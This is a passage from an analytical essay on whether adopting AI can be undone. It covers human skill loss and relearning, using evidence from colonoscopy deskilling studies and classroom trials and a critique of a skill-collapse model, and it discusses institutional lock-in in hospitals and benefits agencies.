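The council can stop using AI translation, but that won't stop its spread to other towns. If the neighbouring towns have also switched, the regional college that taught interpreting will close for lack of students even if this council switches back. Some results are harder to undo than others. The hospital could reverse a material result, the loss of its interpreters' office, in a week. If the court has dropped its rule that a defendant may ask for a human interpreter, restoring the rule could take a year of argument.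 The symbolic result may last longest, because bilingual teenagers who have never met an interpreter are unlikely to think of becoming one.

Bergen, drawing on the nuclear programmes of India, France and the United States, treats reversibility as dependent on what people can do in their circumstances. So the same translation system could be easy to abandon in a city whose university still teaches interpreting but hard to abandon in this town.

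Bergen ranks four strategies for undoing results, developed for radioactive waste, from most to least reversible. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system help repair itself. The town council would end the contract, and bilingual residents would gradually return to the trade because it paid again. Reconstruction also removes the source, but someone has to rebuild the earlier state deliberately, perhaps with a new training course. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it, as when a hospital keeps the AI for routine appointments but forbids it for consent to surgery. Compensation is for the victims of harm that nobody could contain. A patient would want to know which of these a council means when it says it can "put right" any problem with AI translation, since it might mean any of them.

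Bergen also describes three dilemmas. The first is internal to the idea, because a step that helps with one of the two abilities can damage the other. Treating nuclear waste to transform its long-lived components would undo more of the hazard than burying it, but it requires complex plants that could themselves become locked in. The same could happen in the town if the supplier hired the former interpreters to check the AI's output. Mistakes would be easier to correct, but the council would find it harder to leave the supplier, because the interpreters it needed would be working there.

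A technology needs some stability to work at all. AI translation is most useful to the hospital when every department uses it and staff have built their routines around it, but those routines also make it hard to remove. If the hospital kept a complete human translation service running alongside the AI, it could go back at any time, but it would save no money because it would be paying for both.

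The third dilemma is ethical, and Bergen draws it from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. People need technology to meet their responsibilities to others, but any technology falls short of those responsibilities, so the people it fails should remain able to change it. No formula settles how much help to give up to keep that possible. If the AI lets a Tigrinya speaker describe her chest pain at three in the morning, when no interpreter was ever on duty, any money the council spends on keeping its options open leaves less for helping patients like her.

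Bergen concludes that some reversibility is desirable and feasible, but full reversibility is neither. The internal dilemma is the biggest problem for the reversibility test, because "how hard would this be to undo?" may not have one answer. Some trends are easy to stop but leave lasting damage, while others are almost impossible to stop even though their damage is easy to repair. Someone who applies the test should estimate separately how hard it would be to stop the trend and to repair its damage.

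### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Compensation comes last in Bergen's ranking because it does not bring back what people lost. This hardly matters when money can undo the loss. If the council had signed a ten-year contract with a large exit fee, enough money to pay the fee would have restored its flexibility. But the last two interpreters of the regional language had grown up speaking both languages at home, and knew the families they interpreted for. After they died, the council could train replacements, but it could not give them that upbringing or the same knowledge of the families.

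The two cases match Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility, lost options and distinctive loss. In a later article, *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein extended both conceptions beyond the environment to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

Option value captures only the first, because it measures the worth of being able to choose differently later. Suppose the council knows for certain that relying on AI alone is worth 10 to the town and that keeping the interpreters is worth 7, of which 3 reflects people's attachment to a human tradition. No discovery could change the decision, so the quasi-option value of keeping the interpreters is zero. But if the council dismisses them, the tradition ends, and people lose something unique that was worth 3 to them. That loss can be worth mourning even when everyone knows that they would make the same choice again.

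An economist could correctly reply that the calculation did include the loss, as part of the 7. Sunstein accepts a similar point about nature. Many people would pay to preserve a wilderness they will never visit, and American federal courts have told agencies to count this "existence value" when assessing damage to natural resources. But existence value is part of what an option is worth, so it has to go into the payoffs before anyone calculates the value of keeping the choice open.

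Sunstein also grants that people trade unique things against ordinary ones all the time. Nobody will pay an infinite sum to keep a friendship, for example. He objects only to treating the price as an equivalent, because someone who thinks a friend is interchangeable with a sum of money has misunderstood friendship. This distinction affects which remedies will satisfy people. Environmentalists who value a wild river for its origins and history will not accept an artificial watercourse in its place, however well it carries water. Similarly, a better translation system would not satisfy a resident who misses the two interpreters.

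It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a remedy has worked. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. A council officer who does not speak the regional language, for example, may never know whether a remedy has been enough for those who do.

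Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses. The first is to keep options open under uncertainty, and it is the only one that concerns option value. The second is that people have reason to care about preserving some goods even beyond their own lives, and the third is that they may have duties to future generations. Either of these last two reasons could count against letting the regional interpreters' tradition die out, even if the council were sure it would never want the interpreters back.

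However, either choice can lead to both kinds of loss. Sunstein points out that measures against climate change may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. If the council keeps its interpreters and turns down the AI, and a patient dies because nobody could understand her at night, her death is also a permanent and unique loss.

### Whether AI is a functional substitute

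A functional substitute is something different that does the same job as what was lost. The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline counts such a substitute as recovery, so the supplier could argue that the town has nothing to reverse, because people still understand their doctors, which was the purpose of having interpreters.

An interpreter may also notice that a patient is nodding without understanding, or explain to a surgeon why a family will not discuss a diagnosis in front of the grandmother. AI may be able to do much of this, and the hospital could find out by comparing how well patients understood their treatment with interpreters and with AI. If the AI did better on every measure, it would be a functional substitute for the service the interpreters provided.

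The AI is still no substitute for the town's ability to interpret without it. The reversibility test concerns what people could do if the AI turned out badly, and they could not then fall back on the AI itself. The council could reduce its dependence by keeping a contract with a second supplier, which would protect it if the first raised its prices or went out of business. The second contract would help less if both systems made the same mistakes, for instance because their developers had trained them on the same texts in the regional language.

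This does not show that the town should keep its interpreters. Societies often let backups disappear, and few people think cities should have kept stables in case lorries stopped working. The value of a human backup depends on how likely the AI is to fail and how much harm the failure would do before anyone could respond. The supplier would leave out both factors by arguing as if a good service needed no backup.

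People's values also influence what they accept as a substitute. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part, and found that 74.7% gave no definition and 27.5% contained statements that warned of an outcome or conveyed urgency. They conclude that in environmental research "irreversible" seems to have become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. An ecologist who calls a forest's decline irreversible is usually also expressing disapproval, unlike a physicist who calls a process irreversible.

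This is awkward for the reversibility test, which was supposed to let people set aside their disagreement about value. In the town, a hospital manager who cares only about accurate translation would say nothing needs restoring. A judge who wants human interpreters in court would say that restoring them after six years takes €900,000 and three years. A speaker of the regional language who misses two particular people would say that what was lost cannot be restored. All three could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the change is reversible, because they value different things.

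Buhr and colleagues recommend that scientists define the term and state the scales of time and space they mean. For a social change, people would also need to state what they want to restore and who would have to restore it. The manager could then accept the judge's estimate of the cost of going back to human interpreters, but the two would still have to argue about whether a court needs them.

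## Lost human skills and whether they come back

In giving a figure of €900,000 and three years, the judge assumed that someone could still teach new interpreters. That depends on what a society has lost. Practitioners may have got worse at a skill because a machine now does the work for them (deskilling). A cohort may never have learned the skill because it used the machine from the start (never-skilling). Or the teachers may have retired and the training posts closed, leaving nowhere to learn it.

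Deskilling should be the easiest of these to undo, because people who have done a task before usually retain some of the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, calls the remedy straightforward in principle: give people back the practice that AI displaced. Deskilling is also easy to notice, since a doctor who used to pass an assessment now does badly on it. A doctor who never learned the skill has no earlier result to compare with and may not realise what she is missing. She needs the whole training, which her older colleagues can still provide. Once they have gone, the hospital has to train new teachers first.

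A lost skill takes much longer to recover when nobody is left to teach it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a hospital with teachers can restore deskilled doctors with a three-month refresher course and train new ones in five years, and that a doctor needs five more years of practice before she can teach. If no teachers remain anywhere, the first recruits need at least five years to teach themselves, five to practise and five to train the next cohort, so the first properly taught doctors arrive after at least fifteen years.

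One loss can also lead to the next without anyone making a further decision. A health service that stopped teaching unaided diagnosis would at first have only rusty doctors, then a mixture of rusty and untrained ones, and after about forty years none who had ever diagnosed a patient unaided. Researchers have mostly studied the beginning of this sequence, over periods of a few minutes to a few months.

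### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked this rate at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The system turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

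The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, looked for direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians and found only this study. The study is weak evidence for such a large worry because it was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors or different patients could account for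 some of the fall, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. One is that the doctors' other results did not clearly get worse. For example, they found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. If the doctors did lose some ability, it does not seem to have affected their detection of the growths that matter most.

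Another result in the study casts some doubt on the deskilling explanation. On days with AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is above the 22.4% on days without it but below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. If their unaided skill had fallen, AI did not fully make up for the loss. A change in patients or workload would have lowered both rates, which seems a simpler explanation. Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose skills AI had already weakened.

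Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study would not show that the fall was irreversible. When the researchers measured the doctors, they were still using AI on other days. Nobody took the system away and waited to see whether the rate recovered.

A Norwegian trial came closer. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

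| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but they kept hardly any of that gain afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, and that doctors recover when they stop using AI.

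This is possible, but the trial can't confirm it. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the middle phase, so nobody knows how well they would have done without it then. They may have lost some skill and recovered it, or never lost any. The result for the experienced doctors is also imprecise enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the inexperienced group was gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held up after AI arrived.

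To measure recovery, researchers would have to test unaided skill before AI is introduced, on randomly chosen days while it is in use, and at intervals after it is withdrawn. They would also need a comparison group that never had it. No trial seems to have done all of this. Until one does, the claims that AI deskills doctors and that they recover after it is withdrawn are both guesses from short studies of one procedure.

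### Learners who let the machine do the work

There is better evidence that people learn less when a machine does their practice for them. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions covering some 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another had a GPT-4 chatbot that would supply answers, and a third had a version that gave hints instead.

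*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises the results. The unrestricted chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint version raised them by 127%. When everyone then sat an exam without AI, the pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while the pupils who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had never had it.

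The 17% is a shortfall in learning. The trial compared pupils who had practised in different ways, so it doesn't show that anyone forgot maths they had once known. Nor does it show that the shortfall was permanent. The weaker pupils could presumably catch up on four sessions' worth of maths with a few evenings of revision. The serious worry is about pupils who practise this way for ten years, which no trial has studied.

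Anthropic has evidence about adults at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with seven or more years of experience, and gave them 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. All could search the web and read the instructions, and a random half also had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

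Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The programmers with AI did not finish significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

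Quiz scores differed widely depending on how the programmers used the AI. Four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%, almost as high as the group that had no AI. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked only about concepts may already have been better or keener programmers.

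None of the programmers in the trial had used Trio before, so they had no skill in it to lose, although the trial is sometimes presented as evidence that programmers are losing their skills. They earned a flat fee for finishing quickly, had no reason to care about Trio afterwards, and took the quiz straight after the task. A programmer who did badly on it could probably read the documentation the next morning and catch up. The result is more troubling if a junior programmer approaches every new tool this way, because then she never develops the general ability to find errors that would let her catch up quickly.

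Several other experiments from 2026 found losses. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes randomised experiments with 1,222 people in arithmetic and reading comprehension. After only 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Lost persistence may be easier to restore than lost skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to do so.

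Other studies found gains in skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied for one session without AI improved their scores on an unaided test by about one standard deviation, and those with access to AI improved by about a quarter more. A smaller gain remained a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication with an AI that assessed and guided them, and improved by nearly one standard deviation. Tsipursky reports a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI suggested replies to customers. When the system went down, agents who had worked with it kept some of their higher productivity, apparently because they had picked up habits from the suggestions.

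Fan thinks the difference depends on who does the thinking. In the Turkish school, where researchers assigned the tools at random, the chatbot that gave answers did harm and the one that gave hints did not. In most of the other studies, people chose how to use the AI, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) has the same limitation. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of the elite contests, which forbid AI. The contests may encourage people to use AI as a tutor, or may just select people who would have done so anyway.

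Very little of this research covers a long enough period to show much about reversibility. Fan cites one trial, by Barcaui, in which 120 students studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. So the gap can last for at least six weeks if nobody tries to close it. The trial did not measure how much extra study would have closed it, which is what matters for the revoking cost. Fan also warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations, because the trials are small and the companies that hold data on millions of users don't measure what those users can do unaided.

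### How quickly people relearn

An accountant who has forgotten how to do a task might score the same on a test as one who never learned it, but the first will usually be able to do it sooner. Unaided performance is therefore a poor measure of reversibility, and the time it takes to regain the skill is a better one.

Psychologists have studied relearning since 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later learned them again. After 31 days, relearning a list took him about a fifth less time than learning it had at first. Meaningful material seems to last much better. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on the Spanish they had learned at school, some of them fifty years earlier. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then stayed roughly level for decades, even though most of them had hardly used it.

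Skills at work do decay, though. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 53 articles on how trained skills fade without practice. After more than a year, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop. Physical skills held up better than mental ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes the same pattern in aviation, where pilots who rely on automation can still handle the controls well but become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A doctor or a programmer would need these same abilities if an AI system went wrong.

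Organisations can lose skills without noticing the loss until they remove an automated system. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *AI Debris* (2026) cites this study in arguing that removing an AI system does not by itself restore the abilities it displaced, because the organisation may also lack skilled staff and have lost confidence in human judgement. That is surely right immediately after removal, but accountants who once knew the work and can still consult its rules are well placed to relearn it.

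The US Navy has deliberately brought a skill back. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position by the stars, because satellite navigation was much more accurate. It resumed lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signal. Rear Admiral Michael White, who then ran the Navy's training, told the American broadcaster NPR in 2016 that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching the subject.

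The Navy had several advantages in restoring celestial navigation. The method is explicit, with published tables, and students can check their answers against a satellite reading. Older officers still remembered it, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the Navy had people to learn from. It could also keep using satellites while its officers practised with sextants. But it restored only short lessons, which would not make a young officer as good as a navigator who had used the stars every night for years. The case shows that an institution can restore a basic skill after a gap of a decade or so if people somewhere can still teach it.

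Nuclear weapons design is a harder case because so much of it is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for a 1995 article. The designers had computer models, but they relied on judgement to decide how far to trust them, and they had learned that judgement from older colleagues and nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, later generations would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it. They could still do it, but it would take them much longer than one would expect given that all the documents exist.

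Something like this happened on a small scale with Fogbank, a secret material used in an American warhead. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that it needed an impurity that had been in the original raw material and that modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had never known about the impurity, so even perfect notes would have left it out. The recovery took years, and the US Government Accountability Office put the cost overrun at nearly $70 million and the delay to the warhead programme at about a year.

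The US government recovered the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, because it had the money and a strong desire to do so, and existing warheads still contained the original for comparison. A hospital that lost the ability to diagnose without AI would have less money and only textbooks and old scans to check its work against. It might not discover what those left out until patients were harmed.

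Most of the skills that AI is taking over probably fall between these cases. Learning the commands of a programming library is like celestial navigation, since the documentation is complete and a program either runs or doesn't. Nedelcu says experienced engineers can sense that a large design will fail in two years. That skill is closer to designing weapons. If so, losing the senior engineers who could teach it would matter far more than a bad quiz score, and the fall in junior hiring matters mainly because it leads to that loss.

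AI might also make relearning faster. The trial by Kumar and colleagues suggests that it can be a good coach, and an AI trained on the work of the last experts might preserve some of what they knew. That would help a society that went back to human skill out of preference, but much less so if people went back because they could no longer trust the AI.

### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han, in *The enrichment paradox*, base their estimate of centuries for recovery on two equations. Let $H$ be human capability, from 0 to 1, and $D$ the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Then

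$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\left[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D\right]$$

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by $\alpha$ and forget at a rate set by $\beta$. They learn only from tasks they do themselves, hence the factor $1-D$, and they learn faster if they already know something, hence the factor $H+\varepsilon$. The small number $\varepsilon$, normally 0.01, stands for what schools and training could teach someone starting from nothing. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own (with strength $\gamma$) and when others are delegating (with strength $\delta$).

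As long as $K$ is below 1, the equations have two stable states: people either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. A population between the two drifts towards one or the other, depending on where it starts. Delegation makes people less capable, which gives them more reason to delegate, and past a certain point this feedback sustains itself.

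To find that point, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They set the critical threshold $K^*$ where the fall was steepest, near 0.85. They also estimated $K$ for real systems by dividing AI scores on four tests by expert human scores. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 on that measure in March 2023, so if the estimate is right, the world passed the threshold years ago.

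The 0.85 threshold partly reflects how skilled the simulated people were at the start. The equations have no break at 0.85, because the skilled state remains stable until $K$ reaches 1. The number comes from the simulation, where people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. With the paper's usual values of 0.5 for both $\gamma$ and $\delta$, delegation rises whenever $K$ is greater than $H - D$, which for these people means an AI capability above 0.7. For people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their tasks, it would have to be above 0.93. The paper reports that a population starting there keeps nearly all its skill for any $K$ below 1.

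The evidence behind the model is also thin. Park and colleagues fitted it to four fields, and in each they used a single observed decline to calculate a single forgetting rate:

$$\beta = -\frac{\ln(1-\text{decline})}{t}$$

For the Polish doctors, a relative decline of 21% in 12 weeks gives $\beta = 0.02$ per week. The model has one parameter to adjust and only one number to match, so it is bound to fit perfectly, and a model in which skill simply fades would fit equally well. The paper acknowledges that these fits cannot reveal error. Some of the declines are also questionable. The paper treats the 17% shortfall in the Turkish school as forgetting, though those pupils had learned less than others and may not have forgotten anything. It also treats the finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% decline in capability.

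None of the four fits provides evidence about recovery, because they all set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 1 in advance. A further test does estimate $\alpha$, using 102 maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. It fits the scores well with only three parameters. But many other things affected schools in those years, and none of the countries gave up the internet, so this test can't show how skill recovers either. By the paper's own account, the evidence supports its rates of decay but not yet the threshold or the two stable states.

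### How long recovery takes in the model

The claim about centuries can be checked without any new data. Suppose that a society has lost a skill completely and then stops delegating altogether, so that $H$ starts at 0 and $D$ is 0. The forgetting term disappears, and the time needed to get back to half of full capability is

$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{1/2}\frac{dH}{(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)} = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

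With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the logarithm is $\ln 102$, or about 4.62, and $T$ is about $4.6/\alpha$. The paper instead uses $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, which is $100/\alpha$. At its usual learning rate of $\alpha = 0.05$, the first formula gives about 92 units of time and the paper's gives 2,000.

In the model, whatever people relearn helps them learn more, but the longer figure assumes that they keep learning as slowly as they do at the start. At first $H+\varepsilon$ doubles about every $0.7/\alpha$, and it takes fewer than six doublings to get from 0.01 to 0.51. Elsewhere, the paper gives a shorter recovery time of 77.8 units for the same $\varepsilon$, which is almost exactly what the equation produces if people start at $H = 0.01$. The paper's claim about centuries relies on the longer figure.

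Recovery takes only slightly longer than the loss. With the paper's usual forgetting rate of $\beta = 0.03$, people who delegate everything take about 154 units of time to fall from full capability to 1%. If they then delegate nothing, they take about 168 units to recover from 1% to 99%. At that ratio, a society that had lost a skill over ten years would need about eleven to regain it.

Real skills may not come back this easily. The model represents teachers only through $\varepsilon$, if at all, and recovery time depends surprisingly little on $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, recovery to half would take only twice as long. Fogbank suggests that losing the people who know how something works delays recovery by more than that. This is a reason to doubt the equation, but it doesn't support a figure of centuries, which the equation doesn't yield.

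The collapse is permanent in the model because people never stop delegating. When $H$ is near 0, the bracket in the second equation is close to $\gamma K + \delta D$, which is always positive, so delegation keeps rising towards 1. Even if $K$ were 0, people would keep handing their work to a machine that could do nothing, because everyone else did. That is hard to believe if the machine has obviously failed, but much more plausible if it works, since a hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors has little reason to make them practise.

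Partial practice has a limited effect. In the simulations with $K$ at 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Bringing back a skill that has almost gone takes more practice. Near $H = 0$, learning outpaces forgetting only if $\alpha(1-D)$ is greater than $\beta D$, which at the paper's usual rates means that people must do at least 37.5% of the work themselves. One day a week without AI would fall well short. A health service that wanted its doctors' skill back would have to keep the AI switched off for about two days in every five, for years, and accept that on those days its doctors would miss things the AI would have caught.

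## How institutions become unable to drop AI systems

A hospital may be unable to drop its AI even if its doctors could still manage without it. By the time the hospital wants to, it may have budgeted for fewer doctors, its records may be in the supplier's format, and the hospitals it works with may all have bought the same system.

Part of the explanation is what economists call increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how increasing returns can let chance decide which of two technologies survives. Suppose that hospitals buy one of two AI systems, A or B, one after another. Half of them would get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half would get the reverse. Each earlier buyer adds 0.1 to a system's value for the next one, perhaps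 because the supplier learns from its customers. If $n_A$ hospitals have already bought A and $n_B$ have bought B, a hospital that naturally prefers B will still choose A when

$$8 + 0.1\,n_A > 10 + 0.1\,n_B$$

Once A leads by more than 20, every new hospital chooses it, including those that don't naturally prefer it, so the lead keeps growing.

Until one system leads by 21 purchases, A's lead over B rises by one when the next hospital to buy prefers A and falls by one when it prefers B, like a running count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. One system will eventually reach a lead of 21, after 441 purchases on average. Someone who knew every payoff could predict that one system would take over, but not which one.

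The cost of changing course rises quickly with the lead. Suppose the government wants to keep B in use and pays newcomers to choose it. When A leads by 21, a hospital that prefers B needs a subsidy of only a little over 0.1 to choose it. When A leads by 100, a hospital that prefers B needs 8, and one that prefers A needs 12. Reducing the lead from 100 to 20 would cost about 480, and reducing it from 1,000 to 20 would cost about 50,000. A lead ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to undo. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily move a locked-in market.

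Increasing returns don't always lead to lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the model, Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of adoption level off. If the suppliers had nothing more to learn after 15 customers, the bonus would stop at 1.5, which is too small to outweigh a natural preference worth 2, so both systems would survive. Nobody knows whether the benefits of adopting hospital AI systems level off in this way.

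### Whether lock-in is a mistake

Nobody in the hospital example has made a mistake. If A wins, the hospitals that prefer B get 2 less than they would have if B had won, but the others get 2 more. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call this first-degree path dependence, where an early accident has lasting effects but does no harm overall. In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, they could have known that an available alternative was better but did not choose it.

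Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a failure, and that it should be rare because someone can usually profit by preventing it. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 users. B's owner could pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that if 100 users are expected, B's owner could afford to spend up to 2,090 on this and A's owner only 1,450, so the better technology should win. An AI company that sells its model at a loss to attract customers may be making the same calculation, but a company with a worse model and richer investors could also sell at a loss.

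Some historical cases support them. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. The VHS machines that arrived in 1977 could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax, and were outselling it within months. Even a shared standard can change if its owners cooperate. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it. This should make gauges very hard to change, but in 1886 the railways of the American South changed theirs by moving one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, having agreed on a date in advance.

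Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that this reasoning works much less well outside markets. The southern railways owned their tracks and stood to gain from the extra traffic. Nobody owns a country's system of welfare appeals, so no investor can buy it cheaply, improve it and keep the profit. Pierson adds that government agencies face less competition than firms and learn less from their mistakes, that politicians think about the next election, and that constitutions are often designed to make rules hard to change.

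He also identifies four features of politics that strengthen increasing returns, and all of them apply to a government that automates its decisions. First, people have to act together, so a single agency gains little by leaving a system that the courts and other agencies still use. Second, political institutions bind everyone, including claimants who never agreed to have a machine assess them. Third, people who gain power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, as a large supplier might by lobbying. Fourth, politics is hard to understand from outside, so voters can hardly tell whether an AI system is refusing the right claims.

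Pierson accepts that policy should probably be judged by whether anyone could have done better. But Liebowitz and Margolis apply that standard to choices already made, whereas the reversibility test applies to choices still to be made. A ministry deciding today can't know which of its choices it will regret, but it can estimate what each would cost to undo, and that cost is the same whether or not anyone could have chosen better. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that the ministry should stay where it is if switching costs more than it gains. They would be right, which is a good reason to estimate the cost of switching before making the commitment.

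### How an agency loses its way back

Suppose a benefits agency employs 400 caseworkers, who each decide 500 disability claims a year. It then takes two ordinary steps. It hires a company whose AI can decide all 200,000 claims, and it keeps 40 caseworkers to handle appeals.

The contract lets the agency leave on six months' notice. At first it could do so, because the old files are still in the building and most of the caseworkers would come back. But the agency then moves its records to the supplier's cloud. *Who Can Change Course?*, by Kim Phuc Tran, lists what leaving a cloud provider can involve: rewriting applications to fit another provider's interface, transferring large datasets, replacing the services that check users' identities and monitor the system, rebuilding any models adapted to the agency's own work, and retraining staff. The agency may also find that it can export its records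 but not the reasoning behind them, so a caseworker who opens a file from the third year might see a score of 0.31 with no explanation.

The agency also rewrites its procedures around the AI. Caseworkers used to read a doctor's letter and telephone the applicant. The new form has 150 tick-boxes because the AI can weigh them all at once. Nobody has written guidance on how a person should weigh them. Applying takes ten minutes instead of an afternoon, and by the fifth year claims have risen to 300,000.

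By then most of the old caseworkers have retired or found other jobs, and the local college no longer trains new ones. Some of this may have happened before the AI could do the work, since people have less reason to learn a job they expect a machine to take over. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes such losses as "capability debt", which builds up in an organisation's workforce while its accounts show only the savings. It also describes an "institutional debt" in the wider structures an organisation relies on.

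In the agency's case, those structures include the law. Parliament, pleased with the faster service, gives every applicant a right to a decision within two days. The finance ministry permanently cuts the saved salaries from the agency's budget. Judges begin to accept the scores as evidence in appeals. The supplier had no part in these decisions, and ending its contract would not reverse them.

If the agency switched the AI off now, its 40 caseworkers could decide 20,000 of the year's 300,000 claims, and nearly all the others would miss the legal deadline. Going back to human decisions would take 600 caseworkers, 50% more than the agency ever employed. This is an example of hysteresis, where a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause of the change is removed.

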